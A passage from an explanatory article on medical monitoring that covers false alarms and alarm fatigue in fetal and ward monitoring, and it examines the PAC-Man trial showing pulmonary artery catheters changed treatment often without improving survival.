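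Cesareans rose about as much in trials where doctors had a second test to check for false warnings as in trials where they didn't. The test measures the acidity of a drop of blood from the baby's scalp, which is a more direct sign of a lack of oxygen. It doesn't help much if doctors don't use it, don't trust a reassuring result or can't get the result in time.

False warnings also take up staff attention. When most of a monitor's alarms need no action, staff may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. Nurses may hear unnecessary alarms on every shift, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had over 100 alarms during one emergency.

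Removing some alarms can make patients safer, even if a few of the removed alarms were real. Suppose a ward's monitors sound 200 alarms a day, 10 of which need action, and tired staff respond in time to 7 of those 10. The hospital then widens the limits that trigger an alarm, which cuts the total to 60 a day but also silences one of the real ones. Staff would handle more real problems than before if they responded in time to at least 8 of the remaining 9.

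| | Alarms a day | Real problems signalled | Staff respond in time to | Real problems dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 200 | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Wider limits, staff more attentive | 60 | 9 | 95% | 8.6 |
| Wider limits, staff no more attentive | 60 | 9 | 70% | 6.3 |

The change helps only if staff respond to more than 78% of the remaining alarms. A hospital that counted only alarms would see the same improvement in the last two rows, even though patients would be safer in one and worse off in the other. To find out whether quieter monitors are better, the hospital has to measure how staff respond to real problems and what happens to patients.

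A monitor can draw attention away from the patient even when it gives no false alarms. Continuous CTG usually requires the mother to wear a belt, which stops her moving freely or using a birthing pool. In one British study that Alfirevic and colleagues cite, women felt that the machine had become the center of attention for them and their partners.

### A catheter that changed treatment for four patients in five

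A pulmonary artery catheter is a thin tube that doctors pass through a vein and the right side of the heart into the artery that leads to the lungs. It measures the pressure there and how much blood the heart is pumping. Doctors use these readings to decide how much fluid to give a critically ill patient and which drugs to use for supporting the circulation.

Intensive care units adopted the pulmonary artery catheter as standard care without first testing whether it helped patients, as Harvey, Stevens and colleagues explain in *An evaluation of the clinical and cost-effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (2006). By the time researchers tried to test it, many doctors thought it unethical to withhold. A trial that ended in 1991 randomized only 33 of 148 eligible patients.

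Harvey and colleagues ran a much larger trial, PAC-Man, in 65 British intensive care units. They randomized 1,041 patients whose doctors thought they needed a catheter, and analyzed 1,014 of them. Within two hours of inserting the catheter, doctors reported changing the treatment of 389 of 486 patients (80%). They changed the dose of a circulation drug by more than a quarter in 43% of patients, gave substantial extra fluid to 42% and started a new circulation drug in 32%.

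These changes didn't improve survival. The table shows hospital deaths among all patients and in each of the two kinds of unit in the trial.

| Patients | Died with catheter | Died without catheter |
|---|---|---|
| All units | 346 of 506 (68.4%) | 333 of 507 (65.7%) |
| Units with no other monitor of blood flow | 75 of 105 (71.4%) | 71 of 107 (66.4%) |
| Units that could use another monitor | 271 of 401 (67.6%) | 262 of 400 (65.5%) |

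After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other factors, the risk of death was 1.09 times as high with the catheter as without it (95% interval 0.94 to 1.27). Both groups spent about the same time in intensive care. Inserting the catheter caused complications, such as a punctured artery or an irregular heartbeat, in 46 patients. *Assessment of the clinical effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (2005), the trial's first published report, states that none of these complications was fatal.

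The 80% figure probably overstates how much the display changed decisions. It comes from doctors' reports of what they did because of the catheter, and Harvey and colleagues report no comparable count for the control group. Doctors constantly adjust drugs and fluids for patients this ill, so they would have made some of the same changes without the readings.

Reade and Angus (2006) argue in their critique, *PAC-Man*, that the trial combined two different comparisons. About 79% of the patients were in units where doctors could monitor blood flow in the control group another way, such as with an ultrasound probe in the esophagus. For these patients, the trial compared the catheter with ordinary practice, which often included a different display of similar information. That could hide a benefit of knowing the blood flow at all. The units with no other monitor provide a cleaner comparison. In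 those units, more patients died with the catheter than without it, which gives no sign of a hidden benefit. But with only 212 patients, this comparison could have missed even a large effect in either direction.

The whole PAC-Man trial had about an 83% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point change in mortality, which is a very large effect to expect from a measuring device. The 95% interval for the unadjusted difference runs from about 3 points lower mortality with the catheter to about 8 points higher, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit of three lives saved per 100 patients. Harvey and colleagues combined their results with three earlier trials in general intensive care and again found no clear difference (odds ratio 1.05, interval 0.87 to 1.26).

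### Whether the fault lies in the display or the treatment

A simple formula separates the number of changed decisions from their effect on patients. If $q$ is the share of patients whose treatment changes, and $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are these patients' average risks of a bad outcome under the old and new treatments, then

$$\text{reduction in bad outcomes} = q\,(r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}})$$

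A large $q$ has little effect on outcomes if the term in brackets is close to zero. Suppose the catheter really changed treatment for 80% of patients and reduced mortality by 3 percentage points, the largest reduction within PAC-Man's confidence interval. The new treatment would have lowered the risk of death by an average of less than 4 percentage points among the patients who received it. If the catheter had no effect on mortality, the changes in treatment either made no difference or prevented as many deaths as they caused.

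One possible reason is that doctors misread the catheter. Harvey and colleagues cite a test of 496 physicians in the United States and Canada, who on average answered only 67% of questions about its use correctly. But in PAC-Man, patients did no better in units that had used the catheter more often in the past. This doesn't rule out misreading, because past use is only a rough measure of skill and more experienced doctors might still have misread the catheter.

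Another possibility is that doctors read the catheter correctly but the accepted treatment for those readings doesn't work. Many of the patients already had several failing organs, and correcting their blood flow may have come too late to save them. Harvey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which patients having high-risk surgery benefited when doctors used the catheter to follow a set treatment plan, while critically ill patients with established organ failure did not. This suggests the readings can be useful earlier in an illness. However, Reade and Angus describe a large trial in surgical patients that found no benefit from a similar approach, though most patients in the catheter group didn't reach the plan's targets before or during their operations.

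PAC-Man may therefore have tested British doctors' treatment decisions rather than the catheter itself. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the catheter will use it with the doctors and treatments it has. A correct reading that leads to an ineffective treatment is worth no more to that hospital than a wrong one, and the catheter's benefits must also outweigh its cost and complications.

A trial could separate the two explanations by randomizing the treatment plan as well as the catheter. If patients did better only when doctors had both, the catheter would be useful, but only with the plan. If patients did no better with both, either the plan was wrong or the information couldn't help them. Reade and Angus warn that a negative result might not end the argument, because doctors disagree about how to respond to the readings and could always blame the plan.

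Harvey and colleagues argue that the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove the two options are equal. They estimated that patients would gain an average of 3.95 quality-adjusted life years without the catheter and 3.75 with it, and that the odds were about 4 to 1 that withdrawing it would improve health. Those odds fall well short of the usual standard for a scientific finding, but hospitals have to choose in the meantime, and they have little reason to prefer the option that is probably worse.

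Most of the British units chose to keep another monitor available for the control group, although researchers had tested those devices even less than the catheter. Reade and Angus compare the catheter to a thermometer, which puts a number on a condition that a doctor could assess fairly easily by examining the patient. The number may make the doctor's work easier without improving the patient's health. The newer monitors are less invasive, so they should cause fewer injuries, but they show doctors much the same information. Harvey and colleagues expect them to be no better than the catheter at saving lives.
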